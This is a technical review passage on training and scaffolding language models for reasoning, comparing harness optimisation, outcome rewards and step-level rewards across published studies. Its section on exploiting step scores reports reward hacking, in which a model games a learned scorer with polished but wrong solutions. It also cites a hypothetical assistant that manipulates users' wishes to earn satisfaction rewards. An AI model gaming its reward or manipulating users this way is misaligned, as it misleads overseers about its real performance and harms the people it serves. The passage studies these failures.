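A log can be useful mainly because it shows which parts of the code to change. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser model starts with an almost empty harness and adds to it after failures. The logs record which functions ran, with their inputs, outputs and errors. The optimiser can add a few new functions, but otherwise it can change only the main function and functions that ran during a failure. Without this guidance, success on 50 difficult web-research questions fell from 36% to 18%.

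That ablation removed the limits on editing along with the logs, so the optimiser could rewrite the whole program. The drop may come from careless rewriting as much as from missing information. Each version also had only one training run, and the nine-question drop is about two standard errors before allowing for variation between runs.

A more precise experiment would delete only the model's reasoning and keep the code, scores, prompts, tool calls and stored state. A second version would keep only the reasoning. Running both on text classification, where the logs seemed to help most, would show how much of the 15-point gap depends on reasoning traces.

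### Whether better harnesses add abilities

A better harness might let a model solve new problems or make it more reliable on problems it can already solve. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguished these effects by running each harness up to 128 times on every task. They used Meta-Harness with full access to the logs and a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

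pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random are all failures. Suppose one harness always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has a 40% chance on every task. The first is ahead on a single attempt, by 50% to 40%. With ten attempts the first still solves 50%, and the second solves over 99%.

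On the criminal-charge questions, the optimised harness raised the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving cases that the small model could already solve. Within 64 attempts, it had solved 53 of the 100 cases with the original harness. With the new harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others. The 49 cases account for 21 points of the 25-point gain.

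Kim and colleagues also tested HotpotQA and AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. In each case, they compared a model using the optimised harness with a stronger system using the original harness. The stronger system was a larger model, except on AppWorld, where it was the same model with more reasoning effort.

| Tasks solved at least once | Original harness | Optimised harness | Stronger system, original harness |
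|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, 64 attempts | 53 of 100 | 56 | 60 |
| Hard HotpotQA questions, 128 attempts | 29 of 41 | 29 to 30 | 32 |
| Hard AppWorld tasks, 128 attempts | 52 of 63 | 56 to 58 | 58 |

The ranges come from two separate searches. On hard HotpotQA questions, the new harnesses succeeded more often but made at most one more question solvable. A further search that focused on hard questions raised single-attempt accuracy from 56.9% to 59.3% without making any more questions solvable. On hard AppWorld tasks, the new harnesses made four to six more tasks solvable.

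Better use of tools can explain some of the new successes. One HotpotQA question required the model to find the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the article about the producer, George Litto. The optimised harness searched for what the first search had identified. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times, so the model could already use the information once it was retrieved. A reader can see the repeated search in a log without reading the model's reasoning, but cannot learn of it from a score, which records only that the answer was wrong.

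Criminal-charge prediction has no such searches, because the model works from a fixed set of examples. It is also one of the three datasets in the Meta-Harness ablation, so full logs may have helped there mostly by making better use of what the model could already do. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the proposer's feedback, so their results can't confirm this.

An optimised harness can carry assumptions from its search set into other tasks. On three new datasets, with labelled examples from each and 64 attempts, the same model solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer cases with the text-classification harness than with the original one. For a set of banking questions, the optimised harness selected a prompt that allowed several labels, which suits cases where a defendant faces several charges. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave the expected label and a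 second one about ordering cards, so the scorer marked the answer wrong.

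## Scoring each step or only the answer when training with rewards

Unlike rewriting a prompt or a harness, training with rewards changes the model's weights. Researchers usually vary whether they label only the outcome of each attempt or every step. Step labels have helped systems choose among finished solutions, but the evidence from training is more mixed. Rewards for correct answers alone have produced strong reasoning models, while rewards from learned step scores have sometimes made models worse.

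### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems the model answers wrongly. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step, according to human annotators.

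In the outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 traces per problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. In the process-based method, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Final-answer error was almost the same (23.5% with outcome-based training and 22.3% with imitation), but trace error was 19.8% with outcome-based training and 11.4% with imitation. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-trained model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

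The gap in trace error is uncertain. The outcome-based figure is 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators object, and 31.7% if one objection is enough. By the same two criteria, the imitation figure is 4.8% or 18.0%. This part of the study also doesn't compare two kinds of label for the same traces, because the human solutions contain steps that the outcome-trained model never saw.

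*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that step labels led to clearly more accurate final answers than labels for the answer alone. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. The team used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step. They also trained an *outcome reward model*, which reads a trace and predicts whether its answer is right. Each reward model then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model 72.4%. The team did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

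The two studies mostly agree where their experiments are comparable. Uesato and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model and used them to choose among 96 traces from the model trained to imitate human solutions.

| How the system chose an answer | Basis for the choice | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Answers only | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | Traces, after training on outcome labels | 85.2% | 72.4% |
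| Process reward model | Traces, after training on step labels | 85.9% | 78.2% |

The process reward model did best in both studies, although its lead of 0.7 points on GSM8K is only about nine problems. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as the GSM8K study, a stronger model and harder problems, any of which could explain the larger lead in their study.

The outcome reward model, which read the traces, raised accuracy by 7.5 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH compared with counting answers. Part of that gain comes from the model's training on the scores of many earlier solutions, since counting answers involves no training.

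Lightman and colleagues point out that the MATH comparison is also flawed, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model's training set was much larger and unselected, while the process reward model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that looked convincing. They therefore ran a second experiment in which smaller reward models learned from identical solutions, with the large process reward model supplying the step labels. Models trained on step labels did better at every training set size, even when the outcome labels also came from the large model, which could reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

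The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they gave the same information as the answer labels on correct solutions and added only the mistake's location on wrong ones.

A reward model can partly learn to recognise correct steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained one only on whether the final answer was correct. Its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. This may be why step labels added so little on GSM8K. The result may also be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

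Step labels made little difference when Uesato and colleagues used the reward models to train the language model further, rather than to choose among its solutions. Final-answer error was 12.7% with the outcome reward model and 12.9% with the process reward model, and trace error was 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

### How GRPO learns from answers alone

GRPO needs no reward model if a program can check the answers. The full formula for the advantage of attempt *i* in a group is

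A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage, whether or not the token helped.

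The comparison can still favour useful steps when only the answer is rewarded. If a check on the units appears in both correct attempts and in two of the wrong ones, its advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3, so training tends to make the check more common. A mistake that appears in four wrong attempts and no correct ones has a total of −2.3, and an opening line shared by all eight has a total of zero. These sums simplify the real update, which also depends on how likely the model was to write each token in its context.

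Like ContraPrompt, GRPO compares failed and successful attempts at the same input, but it doesn't analyze what the traces mean. A harmless phrase that happens to appear in both correct attempts gets the same credit as the check. Such accidents average out only over more attempts and problems.

If all the attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model with a 25% chance of success fails eight times in a row about 10% of the time. With a 5% chance of success, this happens 66% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, failed every attempt in a group on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder collection. After one pass of training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. Some of those failed traces may be correct except for one slip, but GRPO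 gives them the same zero advantage as traces that are wrong throughout.

### The case that answers are enough

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1's reasoning, rewarding correct answers and the required format without scoring the steps. In its 2025 report on the model, DeepSeek gave three reasons for avoiding learned step scores. First, general reasoning has no obvious division into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained on learned scores will find ways to exploit them, so the scorer needs repeated retraining.

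R1's success shows that rewarding only the final answer can be enough when a program can check the answer and the starting model already solves some of the problems. It doesn't show how well R1 would have done if it had also been trained with accurate step labels.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make a theoretical case that outcome labels need not require much more data. Suppose every step has its own reward but the learner sees only each attempt's total. The learner looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step, and picks the rule whose totals best match the observed ones. It can then train on these estimated step rewards. For any policy π, meaning any way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated value is at most about

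H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, N is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts do. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts for equal accuracy, which is cubic rather than exponential growth.

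When attempts often pass through the same situations, comparing their totals limits how large the errors in the estimated rewards can be, even if the learner overrates one step and underrates another so that the errors cancel in the total. For example, suppose two different opening steps lead to the same situation, and the attempts continue from there in the same ways. Any difference between the average totals must then come from the opening steps.

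The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that one of the candidate rules is correct, and that the recorded attempts cover the steps π would take. It also assumes the present situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation is all the text so far, so once two traces differ by a single word, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that coverage then depends on whole traces. Since C can grow exponentially with trace length, the theorem guarantees little about ordinary written reasoning.

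### Long traces and hard cases

Traces can cross again if texts with the same logical content are treated as the same situation, as in Emadi's 2026 analysis, the source of the exponential loss of evidence about early steps. Good and bad early steps can lead to overlapping later situations, and each overlap weakens the evidence about which early steps were good. According to Emadi, Jia and colleagues' theorem does not cover long reasoning, because C grows exponentially with the number of steps in his setting.

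Sampling more attempts, as GRPO does, helps only up to a point because attempts that continue from the same step tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, Emadi's result implies that no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones.

Occasional step labels help much more. If a tenth of the remaining signal disappears at each step, judging a step 100 steps before the answer takes about 38,000 times as many attempts as judging one at the end. With a reliable label 20 steps after the step being judged, it takes only about eight times as many. Emadi shows that evenly spaced labels are best when every step loses the same share of the signal. The labels still have to be fairly dense, and their number must grow almost in proportion to the length of the trace.

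He also explains why adding up step rewards can be misleading. One wrong step can invalidate a proof. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, so it would score almost perfectly if rewarded for the number of correct steps. But if its errors are independent, only 37% of its traces are free of mistakes.

R1 doesn't contradict Emadi's bound, which applies when the outcome is the only evidence about a particular step. The same weights produce every part of a trace, so training that strengthens the habit of checking a sum near the end may also make the model more likely to check sums near the beginning. Pretraining also gives a model a good deal of information about correct reasoning before it receives any reward.

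Learning from outcome rewards can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards, even in short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect new attempts as they train. They construct a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with *d*, the number of features that determine the reward, when learning from outcome rewards, but only as *d*² with step rewards. If the exponential were exactly e^*d*, a task with 20 features would need about 485 million attempts with outcome rewards and 400 with step rewards, before allowing for constants and the accuracy required. The same paper gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in tasks with good coverage. Neither result settles the matter for language models, because it is hard to say what good coverage would mean for free-form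 text.

### A judge that learns to find mistakes from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that outcome labels can teach a model to locate mistakes. They used GRPO to train a judge model, which reads a solution it did not write. The judge reasons in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They rewarded only correct verdicts and did not check the step labels during training.

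The test was ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score, F1, combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, one model with 4 billion parameters improved from 63.8 to 77.7, and another, designed to think at length, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. The best earlier process reward model in the comparison scored 78.3. It had 72 billion parameters and used step labels produced by other models.

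Training helped the judge much only when it reasoned before giving its labels. With the same reward, Fan and colleagues found that training raised the first model's score by 13.9 points when it reasoned first and by 0.7 points when it gave its labels immediately. When the judge writes a reasoning trace, training can teach it to check the steps more carefully, which leads to more correct verdicts.

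Their theoretical explanation sets a minimum for how much the judge's trace T reveals about the true step labels Y:

I(T; Y | M) ≥ H(D | M) − h(e) − H(D | Y, M).

M is the model's internal state before it starts to write, D is the true outcome, and e is the judge's error rate. H measures uncertainty in bits, and h(e) is the uncertainty about an event with probability e. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the solution is correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and ends with an error rate of 10%, so h(e) is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero and the trace must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the labels.

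The theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge can find the faulty step, because a trace that contained only the verdict would also satisfy the inequality. The word "wrong" alone implies that at least one step is faulty. The evidence that the judge can locate that step comes from ProcessBench.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at giving verdicts during training, but its ability to find the first mistake peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model with weaker reasoning habits can learn a shortcut to the verdict. The gains were smaller on agents' logs, at 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving something out, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

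Getting better at finding mistakes doesn't necessarily help a judge choose many more correct answers. After training, the stronger judge's ProcessBench score was 25 points higher, but its accuracy in choosing among eight solutions to each problem rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Choosing the most common answer gave 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. The experiment didn't test whether the same kind of reward teaches a model that solves problems to write more correct steps.

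### Step rewards against answer rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a solver with each kind of reward and kept the other settings the same. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K using GRPO with five attempts per problem. The answer reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

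| Reward | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% |
| Answer only | 53.8% |

The 10-point lead for step rewards is far too large to be due to chance in which 1,319 questions were tested, though it could change if the training were repeated. But the experiment doesn't show that better credit assignment caused the lead. The formula combines the step scores into one number for the whole trace, so a correct step in a poor trace still receives a negative advantage, just as it does with answer rewards.

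Two other differences could explain the result. Only the step reward gives the model information about the calculations in the reference solutions. The step reward also gives partial credit. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all five attempts fail 59% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from answer rewards. With step rewards, the failed attempts can still have different scores, so the model can learn from the better ones. Testing a reward for getting close to the correct number, which would also give partial credit, would help separate this benefit from the value of the steps.

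Palandye and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that step rewards also led to better reasoning traces. On 45 questions, they judged 22% of the traces logically valid after training with step rewards and 40% after training with answer rewards, compared with 56% for the untrained model. The traces from step rewards also differed more in length from the reference solutions and had a smaller share of matching steps. The difference between 22% and 40% is in the opposite direction from their conclusion, though with so few questions it is only about two standard errors.

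The step reward improved the answers but apparently not the steps. This is the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues found when they compared imitation with outcome-based training, where the process-based method improved the steps but hardly changed the answers. A program that matches numbers doesn't check whether the sentences between them make sense, so the result depends heavily on what a step reward measures. Training with a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward produced the highest share of valid traces, at 60%, and almost as many correct answers as step rewards alone.

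### When a model exploits the step scores

Most tasks have no reference solution to match, so step rewards usually come from a learned process reward model. Its mistakes matter more in training than in choosing among solutions. When it chooses from a fixed set, only its errors on those solutions can affect the choice. Training changes what the language model writes, so any style the reward model scores too highly becomes more common.

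Agrawal and colleagues trained a model using the product of a trace's step scores as the only reward. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. In one example, the model's neatly numbered solution to a geometry problem received a high score despite a basic error that led to the wrong answer. The process reward model used in training gave the exploiting model's traces an average score of 0.51, while a second one not used in training gave them 0.03.

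The proposed remedy, VeriGate, relies on a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer. If some attempts at a problem are correct and others wrong, VeriGate is identical to GRPO and ignores the step scores. It uses them only when every attempt fails. Each step's value is then its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the trace. To get the advantages, VeriGate subtracts the group's average value and divides by the standard deviation. Different steps in the same trace can therefore receive different advantages.

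The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Separate value for each step | 21.7% |
| Separate value for each step, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

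Step scores hurt performance when they replaced the verifier entirely and helped slightly when they substituted for it only in some cases. Restricting their use made the largest difference. Giving each step its own value then added only 1.1 points, so the experiment provides little evidence for finer credit assignment. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO with no step scores, reached 26.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the improvements were 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the larger model's relative gain comes from one extra correct answer on AIME, where its score rose from 2 to 3 out of 30. The larger model was less prone to exploiting the reward, since training it on the product of step scores lowered its average by only one point compared with GRPO.

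VeriGate's method of calculating advantages blocks one kind of exploitation by subtracting the average, which cancels any effect of style that adds the same amount to the value of every step in the group. But the method may encourage padding, because extra steps with positive scores raise the value of every step before them. Early steps also tend to have higher values simply because more steps follow. In the test with the second process reward model, VeriGate's traces scored 0.14 and the exploiting model's scored 0.03, but both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly.

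Models can also exploit answer rewards when the check is imperfect. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to influence them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no extra reward for changing what users want later. Step-level feedback may therefore be most valuable in tasks without a reliable final check, which are very different from the mathematics problems that dominate the experiments.

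Researchers are also trying to make step checks harder to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned scores with checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a step produces the declared type of output. Persuasive wording can't influence such a check, but a step can produce the right type of output and still be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a reward model to read proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from the proof checker Lean instead of human labellers or estimates from sampled continuations. The reward model can still make mistakes, and a model trained on its scores could learn to exploit those mistakes.

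## Finding where failed and successful attempts part, and training on the difference

Human labellers and proof checkers judge whether a step is correct. Researchers can also score a step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. They keep a trace up to that step, have the model finish it many times, and count the correct answers. This shows where a failed attempt went wrong, and training can then concentrate on that point instead of rewarding or discouraging the whole attempt. Such methods often beat training on whole attempts, but error messages, help from a stronger model or much more sampling may explain part of the gain.

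### The value of one step

The correct answer to the cycling problem is 80 minutes, and the failed attempt left out Ana's ride home. Suppose a researcher cuts that attempt off after each step and has the same model finish it 16 times from each cut.

| Trace kept up to | Correct continuations out of 16 | Value of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| (The question alone) | 11 | |
| The library is 6 km from home. | 12 | +1/16 |
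| At 12 km/h, 6 km takes 30 minutes. | 12 | 0 |
| So Ana rides for 30 minutes in all. | 3 | −9/16 |
| 30 + 20 = 50, so she is away for 50 minutes. | 0 | −3/16 |

The value of a step *s* that follows an opening *p* is the change in success rate that it causes:

value(s) = P(correct | p, s) − P(correct | p).

Before the third step, 12 of 16 continuations succeed. After it, only 3 of 16 do, because most carry on from the false total. The step's value is 3/16 − 12/16 = −9/16, or about −0.56. The standard error is about 0.15, so the drop is almost four standard errors. The +1/16 for the first step could easily be chance. When the success rate is near one half, detecting a true change of 10 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 200 continuations both before and after the step.

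A step's value can differ from its label. For example, the sum 30 + 20 = 50 is correct, but writing it has a negative value because it removes the model's last chance to account for the missing ride.

The four values add up to −11/16, which is the attempt's final score of 0 minus the success rate at the start. GRPO assigns an estimate of this total to every token, while step values divide the total among the steps.

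The measured effect of the omission also depends on the baseline. Some of the 16 continuations from before the faulty step may contain the same omission. If four do, and one of those four still succeeds, then 11 of the other 12 succeed. With those 12 as the baseline, leaving out the ride home lowers the success rate by 73 percentage points instead of 56.

This comparison controls for much more than a retry does. A retry can change every step at once, and in ContraPrompt it also follows an error message. Here the question, the prompt and all the earlier reasoning stay the same, and averaging over many endings removes most of the effect of luck in later steps. When a model solves a problem by writing alone, its only input is the text so far, so Zhang's warning about influences outside the record doesn't apply. An agent's situation also includes files and websites, which the researcher would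 have to restore exactly.

The measured value still depends on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model might notice the omission and recover 15 times out of 16. The numbers also show where the attempt went wrong but not why, so someone still has to read the step to write advice.

### Labels made from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human step labels with automatic ones. A language model finished each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as good if at least one of these continuations reached the right answer. They then trained a process reward model on these labels.

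This rule can mark a bad step as good. After the step that loses Ana's ride home, the success rate is still 3 in 16, so the program would find at least one success and mark the step as good about 81% of the time with eight continuations, and 56% of the time with four. Math-Shepherd compared the automatic labels with human labels on 160 steps and found that they agreed 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. The share of successful continuations, which keeps more of the information, came closer to human judgment as the number of continuations grew. Using the share instead of the rule made no real difference to the finished reward model.

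They also compared rewards after every step with a single reward from an outcome reward model at the end, using PPO.

| Model and test | Before | Reward at the end | Reward after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the step labels required far more sampling than the outcome labels, which needed no extra continuations. The training set had about 440,000 solutions, so if they averaged five steps each, eight continuations per step would mean 17.6 million continuations. The step-trained models also received rewards more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra sampling or the more frequent rewards from the benefit of knowing where a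 solution went wrong.

### A few sentences carry most of the influence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled long traces sentence by sentence. They chose ten difficult MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and had the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

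Their measure of a sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or how far apart two distributions are, between the model's final answers after that sentence and its final answers when it writes something with a different meaning instead. Unlike a step's value, this measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt. It also counts a shift from one wrong answer to another.

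The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so each one required about 14,000 continuations. If a typical continuation is half as long as a trace, analysing one attempt takes about 30 million tokens, compared with about 4,200 for a retry.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, changed the final answer more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Calculation was the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. Its smaller effect makes sense because a plan often determines the calculation that follows, so if the model doesn't write the calculation in one place, it will probably write it in another.

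One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits, so the answer is 19. The success rate fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. An older test, in which the model is stopped after each sentence and made to answer, doesn't reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet worked anything out.

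A final answer would not show that change of plan, and a tidy worked solution might not either. The result therefore supports reading traces, and suggests that readers could concentrate on a small part of each one. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. The model's answers to the ten problems also varied between attempts, and a single sentence is most likely to change the answer on problems like these. The study did not test whether knowing the important sentences helps improve the model.

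### The first visible mistake may not be the cause

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a step that looks reasonable may have caused an error that only shows later in the trace. A reader who checks the trace from the beginning will usually blame the first step that looks wrong, and so may miss the earlier cause.

In their example, the model has to explain what damaged the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the faulty trace makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 describe genetic risk and immune cells correctly. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. A checker that works forwards flags step 5, but the annotated error is in step 2. A rule extractor that made the same mistake might write advice about drug names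 instead of unsupported claims.

Resampling could test the diagnosis that step 2 caused the attempt to fail. If it did, the success rate should fall at step 2, and step 5 should have a value near zero because the success rate would already be low. The example doesn't establish this, and it is hard to see how an unsupported causal claim would lead a model to confuse insulin with furosemide.

Wang and colleagues propose PRO, a method that takes much less compute than resampling. A language model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next. When the two checks disagree, the model examines that part of the trace in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Each rewrite is a small intervention, but PRO judges it by whether the neighbouring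 steps fit together, not by whether the final answer becomes correct.

PRO's advantage over a forward checker called GoV grew with the length of the problem. On an arithmetic task in which later sums depend on earlier ones, PRO was 1 point behind at the smallest size and 3.5, 7.5 and 9.9 points ahead at the next three. At the largest size, PRO scored only 56.5%. With medical traces, PRO located 27% to 42% of the errors, depending on the checking model, compared with 12% to 34% for GoV. It also raised more false alarms than GoV with all four models. On grade-school mathematics, the two methods were close, and with one model they located the same share of errors, 68.1%.

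Language models still often misidentify the step that caused a failure, particularly when the mistake's consequences appear much later in the trace. This limits any method that uses a model's diagnosis of a failed trace to decide what to change.

### Preference pairs that part at one step

Once researchers have found the decisive step, they can train on it with DPO. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

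−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β controls how far π may move from π₀. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose both responses start with the same opening *p* and then differ in one step, s⁺ or s⁻. The probability of each response is the probability of the opening times that of the step, so log π(y⁺) = log π(p) + log π(s⁺ | p), and likewise for y⁻. Subtracting one from the other cancels the terms for the opening and leaves only the difference between the two steps. In Ana's problem, both responses would include the distance and the 30-minute ride, after which the preferred one continues "She also has to ride home" and the other "So Ana rides for 30 minutes in all". Training would favour the preferred continuation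 without discouraging the correct steps before it.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, showed that the choice of pairs matters. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. When they used continuations to find the worst step of each failed solution and cut the solution off there, performance improved as much as it would have with eight times as many problems. Adding correct solutions written by the model itself helped only as much as doubling the number of problems.

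Setlur and colleagues explain that training on pairs of whole solutions encourages every step of the correct one, including useless or mistaken steps, and discourages every step of the failed one. They also prove that DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(value/β), if the two responses share an opening and higher-value steps are suitably more likely to be preferred. With β = 0.5, the step that forgets Ana's ride home would have a weight of 0.32, compared with 1 for a step that changes nothing.

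Most of their experiments used a rougher version, in which the preferred response was a complete correct solution and the rejected one was a failed solution up to its worst step. The results show that locating the mistake helps. But because the two responses could differ from the first word, these experiments didn't test the exact cancellation that a shared opening provides.

Both ways of pairing use full traces, so this comparison tests whether step-level information helps more than outcome labels, not whether traces help more than final answers alone. The eightfold reduction is in the number of problems and doesn't account for computation. Finding the worst step required sampling continuations from every step of eight failed solutions per problem, which pairing whole solutions doesn't require. Those continuations provide information about many more outcomes, which could account for much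 of the gain.

An agent's attempt can branch in the same way at a single decision. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, trained an agent to decide when to look something up in its memory of past tasks. Whenever the agent looked something up during training, the program returned to the point just before the lookup and ran the task again without it. The lookup earned a bonus if the run with it did better or finished sooner, and a penalty if that run did worse.

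Removing this reward lowered the success rate on simulated science tasks from 70.5% to 65.0% and raised the agent's average number of rounds per task from 17 to 27. If there were 200 test tasks, which would fit these percentages, the 5.5-point drop is only a little over one standard error. The branches may also have given the full version more runs to learn from.

A single pair of runs is a noisy measurement too. If a lookup raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the run with the lookup will do better in 30% of pairs, the run without it will do better in 20%, and the rest will tie, ignoring the bonus for speed. The method also needs an environment that the program can restore exactly, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. Text simulators meet this condition, but many real websites would not.

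### A model that re-scores its own failure

Sampling continuations is expensive, so Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model's own judgment instead. In their method, SDPO, the model attempts a problem several times. If one attempt succeeds, the program puts it in the prompt and has the same model recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of a failed attempt. The advantage of a token is

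A = log [ π(token | question, feedback, text so far) / π(token | question, text so far) ],

where the feedback is the successful attempt. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.25 to the words that leave out Ana's ride home. With the successful attempt in view, it gives them 0.05. Their advantage is ln(0.05/0.25), or about −1.6, while words that are equally likely in both cases have an advantage of zero. Training moves the model towards the probabilities it would have with the feedback, so that it can later do without it. Researchers call this self-distillation, because one model is both teacher and student.

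SDPO re-scores existing text instead of generating extra attempts, which is much faster. However, the advantage it assigns to a token is based on the model's own estimate, which may be wrong, whereas resampling measures what happens after the token. Small models seem to produce poor estimates. SDPO clearly beat GRPO with Qwen3-8B, beat it only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 models, and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

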